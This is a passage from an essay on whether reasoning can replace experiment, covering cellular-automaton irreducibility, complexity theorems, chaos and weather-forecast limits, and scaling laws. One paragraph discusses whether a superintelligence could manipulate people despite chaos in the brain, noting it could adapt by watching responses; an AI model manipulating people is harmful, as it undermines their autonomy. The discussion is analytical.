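| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells two places away was black at the start, because the influence of the middle cell arrives twice and cancels. Repeating the argument gives four steps at once, then eight, and so on through the powers of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps cover a million steps. The final colour of a cell depends on only 128 cells in the starting row. It is black if an odd number of them were black.

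Nobody has found anything like this for Rule 30. The direct method of finding one cell's colour after a million steps is to work out every cell that could influence it, which takes a trillion updates.

### Wolfram's claim and his tests

The physicist Stephen Wolfram began running all 256 rules on a computer in 1981 and came to believe that irreducibility is common in nature. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he argues that it will prevent any AI from ever completely solving science. He treats every natural process as a computation. By what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the computations in a brain or an AI are at most as sophisticated as those in the system it studies, so it cannot systematically predict what the system will do in fewer steps than the system itself takes.

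Wolfram adds that an irreducible system always contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that are predictable with limited effort. In Rule 30, for example, the pattern's left edge is always black, black, white from the second step on, however complicated the rest becomes. Wolfram thinks that science has succeeded by concentrating on such pockets, and that AI may help to find more.

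Wolfram tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts that avoid computing every step. In the main test, he trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 32 million examples of one automaton's history, each 64 cells wide. The network saw the top half of each picture and had to predict the bottom half. The examples covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns for a row of 64 cells. The network continued the simple parts of the pattern correctly. In the complicated parts it was often "vaguely right" but missed the details, and once a prediction had gone slightly wrong, it got steadily worse. More training helped, though Wolfram thought the improvement was levelling off.

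Another network had to reduce each picture of an automaton to two numbers and then rebuild the picture from them. After 10 million training pictures, its reconstructions were very approximate at best. A third network received the starting positions and velocities of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, and had to produce their paths all at once. It predicted simple paths fairly well but did worse on complicated ones.

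Wolfram counts the last failure as further evidence that the three-body problem is irreducible. This evidence is weak, because a network can also fail where a shortcut exists. In the same essay's earlier test, a small network learned part of a smooth wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring, but could not continue it, although the wave has a simple formula. The automaton test has a similar weakness. A network built by hand to apply the rule once every layer or two would get every detail right without any shortcut, but training did not find that solution either. The networks were also very small for 2024, when some language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters.

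The principle behind Wolfram's claim is a conjecture, and his conclusion would not quite follow even if it were true. Two computers can be equally sophisticated, in that each can compute whatever the other can, while one needs far fewer steps. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that Wolfram's hypothesis about which automata are irreducible came from numerical experiments, and that it is generally hard to tell whether a complicated-looking automaton is irreducible. The definition of irreducibility is also loose, since "substantially fewer steps" depends on the kind of machine whose steps are counted.

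### What mathematicians have proved

Some computations have no large shortcut. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that, for a given number of steps, there are problems that a computer can solve in that many steps but not in substantially fewer. It is harder to determine whether this applies to systems that anyone has reason to study.

Rule 110 is the best-understood case. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) states that a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Cook had earlier proved that the rule can imitate any computer. The starting row contains the program and its data, surrounded by patterns that repeat forever to the left and right, and the automaton carries out the calculation. Some questions about its distant future are therefore undecidable, meaning no method is guaranteed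 to answer them in a finite time.

Running the rule always gives the state of a particular cell after a million steps, so undecidability does not settle how hard that state is to predict. Cook's proof did not settle this either, because it used an intermediate system that was exponentially slow at simulating a computer, so a calculation of modest length could take Rule 110 an astronomical number of steps. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that Rule 110 can simulate a computer with only a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the original number.

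Their result concerns the problem of deciding whether a given cell is black after t steps from a given starting row. The class P contains the yes/no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input. This problem belongs to P because the input includes t written as t separate marks, which makes the input long enough for step-by-step simulation to count as polynomial. A smaller class, NC, contains the problems that can be solved much faster when many processors work at once. With a polynomial number of processors, the time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million digits, the logarithm is about 20, so the time might be proportional to 20² = 400 rather than to a million.

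Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be translated into a question about Rule 110 with little computation. A dramatic parallel speedup for the automaton would therefore provide one for every problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most computer scientists think the two classes are different, though nobody has proved it. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* compares the surprise of finding them equal to that of learning that P equals NP.

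The theorem relies on this assumption, and it rules out less than irreducibility would. It excludes a parallel method that cuts a million steps to a few hundred, but not one that cuts them to a thousand, the square root of a million. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in treating Rule 110's ability to imitate a computer as showing that every step must be simulated in sequence. The proof also covers only the hardest starting rows. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, notes that Rule 110's universality depends on a repeating background, and that with a blank background it is decidable whether one given configuration ever leads to another. The theorem also does not extend to Rule 30. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) names Rule 110 as the simplest automaton of this kind with a proof of P-completeness.

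Similar theorems cover models that look more like physics. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves the result for two standard models of a fluid, in which particles move and collide on a grid. Cristopher Moore proved it in three or more dimensions for a simple model of a magnet at absolute zero, where each atom follows the majority of its neighbours. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) may be the best support for Wolfram's idea that irreducibility is generic. A turmite is a point that moves around a grid, turning left or right according to the state of each cell it enters and changing that state. The paper proves P-completeness for every nontrivial rule in this family.

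### Quantum systems

In quantum mechanics, even a single step can require too much computation. Two particles with two states each, such as electrons whose spins point up or down, have four joint states (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). Three such particles have eight, and n have 2^n. A quantum description assigns a number to each joint state. When the particles interact, these numbers generally cannot be reduced to a separate description of each particle, so an exact record of the whole state takes 2^n numbers.

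For n = 50 that is

2^50 = 1,125,899,906,842,624 ≈ 1.13 × 10^15

A general quantum state of 50 two-state particles takes 2^50 numbers to describe. At 16 bytes each, these fill about 18 million gigabytes, and a computer has to update them at every step. Each added particle doubles the total, and 300 particles require more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fifty particles that start out independent and do not interact need only 100 numbers. Some exact methods avoid storing the whole list, but in general they take enormously long to run. Practical calculations of materials rely on approximations.

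A quantum computer avoids the storage problem because its n two-state components can take on the state of the particles. It could therefore simulate the system efficiently, but it would not necessarily finish any sooner. In *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians*, Berry, Ahokas and colleagues (2007) gave an algorithm whose number of steps grows only slightly faster than the length of time simulated. They also proved that no general method can make the number of steps grow more slowly than that time, a result known as a no-fast-forwarding theorem.

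A Hamiltonian is the table of numbers that determines how a quantum system changes. The proof builds one that acts like two parallel railway tracks, each with stations numbered 0 to N. There is a hidden digit between each pair of neighbouring stations, and the tracks cross wherever the digit is 1. The system starts at station 0 of the first track and after a fixed time is certain to be at station N. It ends on the second track if the number of 1s is odd and on the first if it is even, so simulating the system reveals which is the case. Even a quantum computer needs at least N/2 digit lookups to find this out reliably. Each lookup in the Hamiltonian's table reveals at most two digits, so the simulation needs at least N/4 table lookups. The simulated time, in units that take account of the system's energy, is πN/2, so the minimum number of table lookups grows in proportion to the time. For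 N = 1,000,000, simulating about 1.57 million units of time takes at least 250,000 table lookups.

This theorem does not depend on an unproved belief about P and NC, but it does assume that the simulator can learn about the Hamiltonian only by looking up individual entries, and so cannot exploit a formula for the whole table. The system must also be able to grow as the time gets longer, although adding particles in proportion to the logarithm of the time is enough. The theorem concerns the worst case. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (Atia and Aharonov, 2016) dropped the lookup assumption and showed that no general procedure can achieve an exponential speed-up for Hamiltonians of this sparse type, unless two classes of problems that are almost certainly different are the same.

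### Predicting only the large-scale pattern

These results all concern exact prediction, but people seldom need to know the colour of every cell. Coarse-graining replaces the detailed description with groups or averages. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried it systematically on the 256 automata and published a first account in 2004, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and a longer one later.

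They divide the row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with a single new cell, whose colour depends on what the block contained. They then look for an automaton that acts on the new cells. For every starting row, replacing the blocks and running the new automaton for one step must give the same row as running the original for N steps and then replacing the blocks. With two colours, there are 65,534 replacements to try for blocks of four cells and more than four billion for blocks of five.

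Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions of them made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether these 16 rules could not be coarse-grained or their computers were too slow to find the right replacement, but they suspected the latter. Rule 154 behaves quite simply, so the exceptions were not just the most complicated automata.

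The usefulness of a successful coarse-grained model depends on what information it loses. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in pairs and recorded only whether a pair held no cars, one or two. The new automaton omits the exact position of a lone car, but a traffic planner would lose little by using it because it still shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed.

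Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Replacing each block of three cells with a single cell, black if all three are black and white otherwise, gives Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step. Black regions therefore shrink at a steady rate, and it is easy to calculate when they will disappear. But seven of the eight possible blocks become white, so the differences between them are lost. For a block to be black after 30 steps of Rule 146, 63 adjacent cells must all have been black at the start, and the chance of that in a random row is about 1 in 9 × 10^18. For nearly all starting rows, the coarse version soon turns entirely white, while Rule 146 keeps producing its complicated pattern.

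Coarse-graining also works on Rule 110, but only in limited ways. Using blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks by merging them with others. The differences between the merged blocks don't affect the long-run behaviour, so the new automaton is as hard to predict as the old one. They also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. They could do this because Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can appear only in the starting row. Marking that sequence black and every other block of five white gives an automaton that is easy to predict, but the prediction is only that the sequence will be absent after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that this case is trivial.

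They found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. After they filled in the parts of its rule that the design leaves open, a coarse four-colour version captured three kinds of lasting structure and left out everything else. This version's rule copies each cell unchanged, so predicting it takes no effort. An automaton that can imitate any computer can therefore have large-scale features that are both easy to predict and informative about what it does.

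Israeli and Goldenfeld also explain why they succeeded so often. A rule for blocks of four cells has a table of 16,384 bits, but the whole table follows from the original eight-bit rule, so it is highly compressible. Its regularities make a simpler version much easier to find. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules had a coarse version with two colours, compared with one in 16 million automata with random four-colour tables. They conjecture that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. Their numerical evidence is good, but they have no proof, and some of the coarse versions the conjecture covers are as trivial as Rule 0. The method is related to renormalization, which physicists use to explain why large systems often obey simple laws.

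The 240 successes show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects. Neither they nor Wolfram's pockets show that these are the respects people care about. An engineer can sometimes choose the question, or design a product to stay within a pocket, but a doctor who wants to know whether a particular drug will harm a particular patient can't switch to an easier question.

### Hard cases and typical cases

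A proof that some cases are hard reveals little about the others. In the proof for Rule 110, the hard starting rows encode computer programs for the automaton to run. A row that arose in some other way may be much easier. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) gives an example from quantum physics. A no-fast-forwarding theorem applies to a class of systems with local interactions as a whole, but a quantum computer can simulate some models of magnetism in that class in fewer steps than the theorem's limit. Proving a new theorem still requires constructing hard cases. *Root-sparsity scaling for Hamiltonian simulation, differential equations and linear-system solvers* (October 2026) again derives its lower limit from the problem of deciding whether a hidden count is odd or even.

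Typical cases can also be hard when no theorem proves that they are. Finzi and colleagues' language models failed on rows of Rule 30 that were random, not specially built. For most systems of practical interest, the only evidence of whether typical cases are hard is whether people who looked for a shortcut found one.

### Steps and time

An irreducible process can't be computed in fewer steps, but a computer may still get through those steps faster than the process does. For example, it can simulate a million years of planetary motion in less than a day, without a formula for the planets' positions. A simulation that computes every step is therefore still a shortcut if it takes less time or effort than producing and observing the outcome.

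Small savings in the number of steps are often possible. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe one for Rule 110, in which a table that gives the result for whole blocks of 21 cells moves the automaton forward 21 steps at a time. After the first 21 steps, the method uses only about 3% of the table's entries, because most blocks can no longer occur. This reduces the work by a constant factor, which is useful in practice, but the process remains as irreducible as before.

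A physical process sometimes finishes much sooner than a simulation of it. A simulation that follows every atom of a protein must advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating one millisecond takes a trillion steps. At a thousand steps a second, that is about 32 years of computing. Fifty interacting quantum particles are a more extreme case, because an exact record of their state needs millions of gigabytes, while the experiment needs only the particles and the apparatus to control them.

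Irreducibility alone is therefore not a reason to do experiments. It presupposes that the law and the exact starting state are known, and in chaotic systems even a tiny error in the starting state can ruin the prediction. If the metallurgist knew both for the turbine blade and the crack's growth were irreducible, a laboratory test would be better than a simulation only if the loading machine completed the cycles faster or more cheaply than the computer.

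## Chaos and the limits of measurement

A step-by-step computation gives the right answer only if it begins from the right starting state, and nobody can measure a starting state exactly. This hardly matters for a clock's pendulum, because a small error at the start stays small. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the prediction is wrong, and a faster computer can't correct them.

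Let δ be the error in the measured starting state. After a time t it has grown to roughly

δ × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the system's average rate of error growth. The error grows by a factor of e in each period of length 1/λ. If a prediction stays useful until its error reaches some tolerance Δ, setting δ × e^(λt) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

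t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The natural logarithm, ln, grows very slowly. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to the horizon, however long it was before. If errors double every day, 1/λ is about 1.44 days, so the more precise measurement adds about 20 days. It gives about 20 extra binary digits for each measured quantity, and each doubling of the error uses up one of them.

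The formula assumes a perfect model. A real model adds its own errors at every step, so real horizons are usually shorter.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has argued that chaos sets a low limit on how well any intelligence can do some tasks. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) respond to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature. They imagine a reasoner with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey physics. Its instruments would have finite precision, outside forces would disturb whatever it studied, and heat and quantum effects would add noise. In a chaotic system, reducing these errors only logarithmically increases how far ahead the reasoner can predict.

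*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simplified game in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Two possible paths of the ball, side by side and a tiny distance d apart, meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different places, where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the paths are at least 2L/R × d = 5d apart when they reach the next disk. The uncertainty in the ball's position therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

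If the starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, about 10^-10 metres, 12 bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5^12, or about 244 million, and it reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it altogether. Putting other starting errors into the formula, with a tolerance of 2 cm and growth of exactly five times per bounce, gives these horizons:

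| Error in starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 10^-10 metres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10^-17 metres | 21.9 |

Heninger says that the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics makes it impossible to know the ball's starting position to better than an atom's width. This is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball. The principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow the starting position to be known to within about 10^-17 metres. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would spoil the prediction well before that limit mattered. But the mistake has little effect on the conclusion, because making the limit ten million times smaller only raises the number of predictable bounces from 12 to about 22.

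A quantum calculation would not make the ball's position predictable either. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function spreads at the same rate as the ordinary errors until it covers the whole table. The calculation then gives a probability for each place the ball might be, and nobody knows how to predict which one an observer will see.

### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

Weather forecasters compare their predictions with the outcome every day, so the weather is probably the best-measured case of chaos. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. At that rate, errors grow about sevenfold in two weeks. Halving the starting errors would have extended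 the forecast by five days, so two weeks was not yet a fixed limit.

Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit in 1969. Small eddies in the air change faster than large weather systems, and errors in them spread to larger scales. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* adds up the time this takes as a geometric series. In an illustrative case, an error takes a week to spread from weather systems 1,000 km across to ones twice that size, half a week for the doubling before that, a quarter of a week for the one before, and so on. The total never exceeds two weeks, however small the eddy in which the error began. The horizon formula overestimates how far ahead such a system can be predicted, because beyond some point better measurements extend the forecast by almost nothing.

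In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from starting states that differed by a tenth of the uncertainty in current measurements. After 15 days the forecasts differed almost as much as randomly chosen weather for the season. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reducing the starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts, then about ten days long, by at most five days. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) answers them. Vonich and Hakim cite other simulations with somewhat longer limits, in which errors stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

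Weather forecasts have improved steadily within these limits. Useful forecasts reached seven days ahead about thirty years before the study by Zhang and colleagues, and they gained roughly a day per decade over that period. By 2016, the US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had smaller errors than its two-day forecasts of 1990.

Machine learning has improved forecasts further. In February 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which was trained on past weather. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, out to 15 days. For rain, AIFS adds up to one day of lead time. It is also better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but tends to underestimate their strength.

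According to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, these systems are accurate partly because they ignore detail. They trained networks on a standard toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything at every step. The Lyapunov exponent of the slow variables was also about eight times smaller in the networks given less data. The researchers argue that such a network learns the average effect of the small scales without the errors that grow there.

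They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with the toy atmosphere, because the hourly version needs 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error.

An AI model's insensitivity to small errors is also poor evidence about the real atmosphere. A program that always predicted the seasonal average would be unaffected by these errors but would have no forecasting skill. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four recent AI models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale errors well, although it tested only one starting date.

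### The thirty-day result

Vonich and Hakim's 2025 study seems to challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model in which researchers can calculate how each number in the starting state affects later errors. They ran the model from a date in 2020, compared the result with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the difference. They repeated this while extending the comparison to 14 days. Over 732 start times, the adjusted starting states reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. For 61 start times, they extended the process to 32 days. Predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and showed some skill up to day 33.

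The procedure needs a record of the following weeks' weather, so nobody can use it to make a real forecast. In terms of the data-processing inequality, the data already included the outcome. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast.

The precision required makes this look doubtful. Small differences in GraphCast double about once a day from day 3 onwards. At that rate, the 27 doublings between day 3 and day 30 multiply a difference by more than 100 million. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, but their exact digits mattered. The researchers had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic to forecast much beyond two weeks.

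It is also unclear how much the adjustments corrected the starting state and how much they made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, the error at day 4 fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone for 36 start times and adjusted some of GraphCast's internal numbers instead. This reduced the average error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model.

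Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The benefit of the adjusted state fell from 79% to 31% in GraphCast and rose from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather. In another test, they allowed a different correction to the model for each day, and the error fell by 87%, perhaps because the corrections were fitting the quirks of one sequence of weather. They now say these results make it less certain that their thirty-day result reflects a longer natural limit. The better-supported estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes is still about two weeks, or a few days more.

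### Averages outlast trajectories

We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Climate is the statistics of weather, and it depends on influences such as sunlight, the oceans and greenhouse gases, which change slowly or predictably. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) says that information about the atmosphere's starting state is lost after two to three weeks, and that slower influences become the main source of skill in seasonal forecasts. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) explains that forecasts at this range are useful because they show shifts in probability, such as a change in the chance of an unusually wet season.

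Averaging also extends the range of ordinary forecasts. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) cites earlier work in which forecasts of daily large-scale patterns beat the historical average for two to three weeks. When researchers averaged the patterns over up to 16 days and over larger areas, the forecasts beat it for three to four weeks.

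The same paper finds that existing physics-based forecasts often do worse than the historical average at long range. Heninger and Johnson describe this failure, which they place at about day ten, as an effect of chaos. Chaos explains why the forecasts lose their advantage, but not why they become worse than the average, because a well-calibrated forecast would return to the historical odds once it could no longer improve on them.

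Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but they make exceptions for systems whose statistics change unpredictably and systems that can settle into several patterns depending on how they start. Even predictable statistics have to be estimated from a trustworthy simulation or a long record. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models are poor at predicting extremes that have no precedent in their training data.

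### Steering instead of predicting

A player who can keep correcting the ball's path doesn't need to predict it far ahead, so Heninger's conclusion that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently doesn't follow in that case. For example, a camera could locate the ball to within 0.1 millimetres and a jet of air could nudge it at every bounce. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, when the camera would measure again and the next nudge would remove most of it. Nobody could predict the ball's uncorrected path for more than about three bounces, but the ball could stay between the disks indefinitely if each correction came within that time.

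Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system on a repeating cycle. Such a system often passes close to these cycles but normally leaves them again. Because it is so sensitive, a tiny push at the right moment is enough to keep it there. Controlling some systems requires no measurement. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which rapid vibration can force into a steady upright position.

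Feedback control works only if the controller can measure and act before the error grows too large, and can push hard enough in the right places. Nobody can do this to a storm system over the Atlantic. Feedback control also gives little support to the idea of reasoning without experiment, because it needs constant new measurements.

A simpler answer is to avoid the chaos. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it to them, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. A commenter on the online version of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Engineers do the same when they add damping to a bridge or keep an aircraft away from the speeds at which its wings would flutter. More generally, choosing predictable designs can reduce the need for testing.

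### How much progress depends on long-range prediction

Chaos limits experiments as well as reasoning, so it is a weak argument for experiments over thought. An experiment on a chaotic system shows the exact path the system takes in that run only. Someone who watches one game of pinball learns almost nothing about the ball's path in the next, because no two launches are identical to within an atom.

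Most engineering does not need such answers. A product has to work thousands of times, in copies that differ slightly and under varying conditions, so a design that depended on microscopic details of its starting state would be useless, however it was developed. The hot gas flowing past the metallurgist's turbine blade is turbulent, and nobody can predict its individual eddies for long, but the metallurgist needs the average temperature, the typical size of the fluctuations and the load on the blade. Obtaining those numbers may take a lot of computing or testing, but the prediction horizon does not prevent it.

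The horizon matters more for plans that depend on a particular sequence of events, such as the path of one storm or the decisions of one person months ahead. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They have evidence that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but they say that whether the whole brain amplifies atomic-scale noise into different behaviour is an unsolved problem. A manipulator could also watch how a person responded and adjust, so it would not need to predict every thought.

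*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that chaos prevents further progress, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that it limits certain predictions. The essay says that the dispute depends on how much predictable structure people have yet to find, which the mathematics of chaos cannot settle.

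## Why large systems often obey laws with few variables

Whether reasoning can replace experiments depends on how common compressible structure is. Physicists have general reasons to expect such structure in large systems, and engineers rely on one of them whenever they test a scale model.

### One curve instead of 10,000 runs

The drag force F on a smooth sphere moving steadily through a fluid depends on the sphere's diameter D and speed v, and on the fluid's density ρ and viscosity μ (its resistance to flowing). An engineer who tested ten values of each of these four quantities in every combination would need 10,000 tests.

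But the physics does not depend on whether the engineer measures in metres or feet, so the law must be expressible in ratios that have no units. With five quantities and three basic units (mass, length and time), there are 5 − 3 = 2 independent ratios:

F / (ρv²D²) and Re = ρvD/μ

Re is the Reynolds number, which compares the effect of the fluid's inertia with that of its viscosity. The force ratio can depend only on the Reynolds number, so

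F = ρv²D² × f(Re)

The only unknown is the curve f, and about ten runs are enough to sketch it. Engineers call this method dimensional analysis, and here its acceleration factor is about 1,000. (A sketch is coarser than the full table. If the values of every quantity go up in steps of the same factor, the 10,000 combinations contain only 37 different Reynolds numbers, so matching the table takes 37 runs.)

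A 10 cm sphere has a Reynolds number of about 100,000 both in air at 15 metres per second and in water at 1 metre per second. An engineer can therefore find the drag in air by towing the sphere through a water tank at 1 metre per second and multiplying the measured force by 0.27, the ratio of ρv² in air to ρv² in water.

Dimensional analysis does not supply the curve. George Stokes derived it for very slow flow in 1851, but engineers had to measure it over most of the range. Ten runs could also miss the sudden drop at a Reynolds number of around 300,000, where f falls to less than half its previous value because the thin layer of fluid next to the sphere becomes turbulent. The method also assumes that the engineer has listed all the variables that matter. The dimples on a golf ball make the drop happen at a lower speed, so a rough sphere needs a third ratio, the height of the bumps divided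 by the diameter. An engineer who left this ratio out could not detect the mistake from the algebra.

### Symmetry, locality and separation of scales

A symmetry is a change that leaves a law unchanged. Dimensional analysis uses one such symmetry, which is that changing the units does not change the physics. The laws of physics also seem to be the same everywhere and at all times, so a drag measurement made in Delft in March is still valid in Osaka in July.

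Locality means that what happens at a point depends directly only on conditions nearby. Cellular automata show how much locality and symmetry can shorten the description of a system's rules. In a row of 64 two-colour cells, each cell's next colour could depend on the whole row. A full table of rules would then need 2^64 entries for each cell, or about 10^21 bits in all. If each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, its table needs 8 entries, and the whole row needs 512 bits. If the rules are also symmetric, so that every cell follows the same one, a single 8-bit table is enough for the whole row.

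Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, regard it as a truism that the world is comprehensible because it is compressible, since this only means that laws of nature exist. They attribute our ability to understand the world mainly to what they call lucky facts, in particular locality and the separation of scales. In air, for example, the scales are widely separated, because a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, while the wind around a wing changes over centimetres. So many collisions happen within that distance that only a few averages matter, such as density, velocity and temperature. Molecular details affect the flow only through a few constants, including the viscosity.

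The averaged description can still be enormous. The law of a turbulent flow fits on one line, but Chibbaro and Vulpiani roughly estimate that describing the flow's state takes Re^(9/4) numbers, where Re is the Reynolds number. For a Reynolds number of a million, that is about 3 × 10^13. This is far fewer than the roughly 2.5 × 10^25 molecules in a cubic metre of air, but still too many starting values for anyone to measure.

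Finding the law from records alone is also much harder than using it. One method is to search past records for a state that closely resembles the present one and see what followed. Chibbaro and Vulpiani calculate that if the observer distinguishes 100 levels of each variable, finding a close match takes about 100^6 = 10^12 observations for a system with six variables and 10^16 for one with eight. They conclude that even very large datasets are too small to model complex phenomena without some theory. The estimate applies to an observer who assumes almost nothing about the law. Someone who knows the law is local can study a small region with few variables, and someone who also knows the form of the equation may need only enough data to find its constants.

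### Renormalization

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld coarse-grained an automaton by replacing blocks of cells with single cells. In renormalization, physicists do this repeatedly to a model of matter and track how its parameters change. They might model a magnet as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. They replace each small block of atoms with one that points the way most of the block does, work out what forces between the new atoms would produce the same large-scale behaviour, and then repeat the process on the new grid.

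Physicists call parameters that grow at every round relevant and those that shrink irrelevant. If a parameter halves each time the block size doubles, 20 doublings reduce it by a factor of about a million, while the block grows only from the spacing of atoms to about a quarter of a millimetre. Materials that differ only in their irrelevant parameters therefore follow the same large-scale law.

This is most striking near critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, note that one simple model describes the fluctuations of magnets, of liquids about to become indistinguishable from their vapour, and of pairs of liquids about to separate. An experiment on one of these systems therefore reveals something about the others, but not their critical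 temperatures, which depend on details that renormalization discards. Iron's critical temperature, for example, is about 770 °C, and nickel's is about 355 °C.

### Sloppy models

Models of cells and machines often have dozens of parameters and no obvious way to group the parts into blocks. Researchers can still ask which parameters affect the predictions. A model with many parameters is called sloppy if its predictions depend on only a few combinations of them.

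The usual tool for finding these combinations is the Fisher information matrix. If a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on makes predictions y₁, y₂ and so on, and every measurement has a random error of typical size σ, the matrix has the entries

g_jk = (1/σ²) × Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂θₖ)

Each derivative is the rate at which a prediction changes when one parameter changes and the others stay the same. The matrix's eigenvectors are combinations of parameters that the data determine independently. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and the data determine that combination to within about 1/√λ. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones sloppy.

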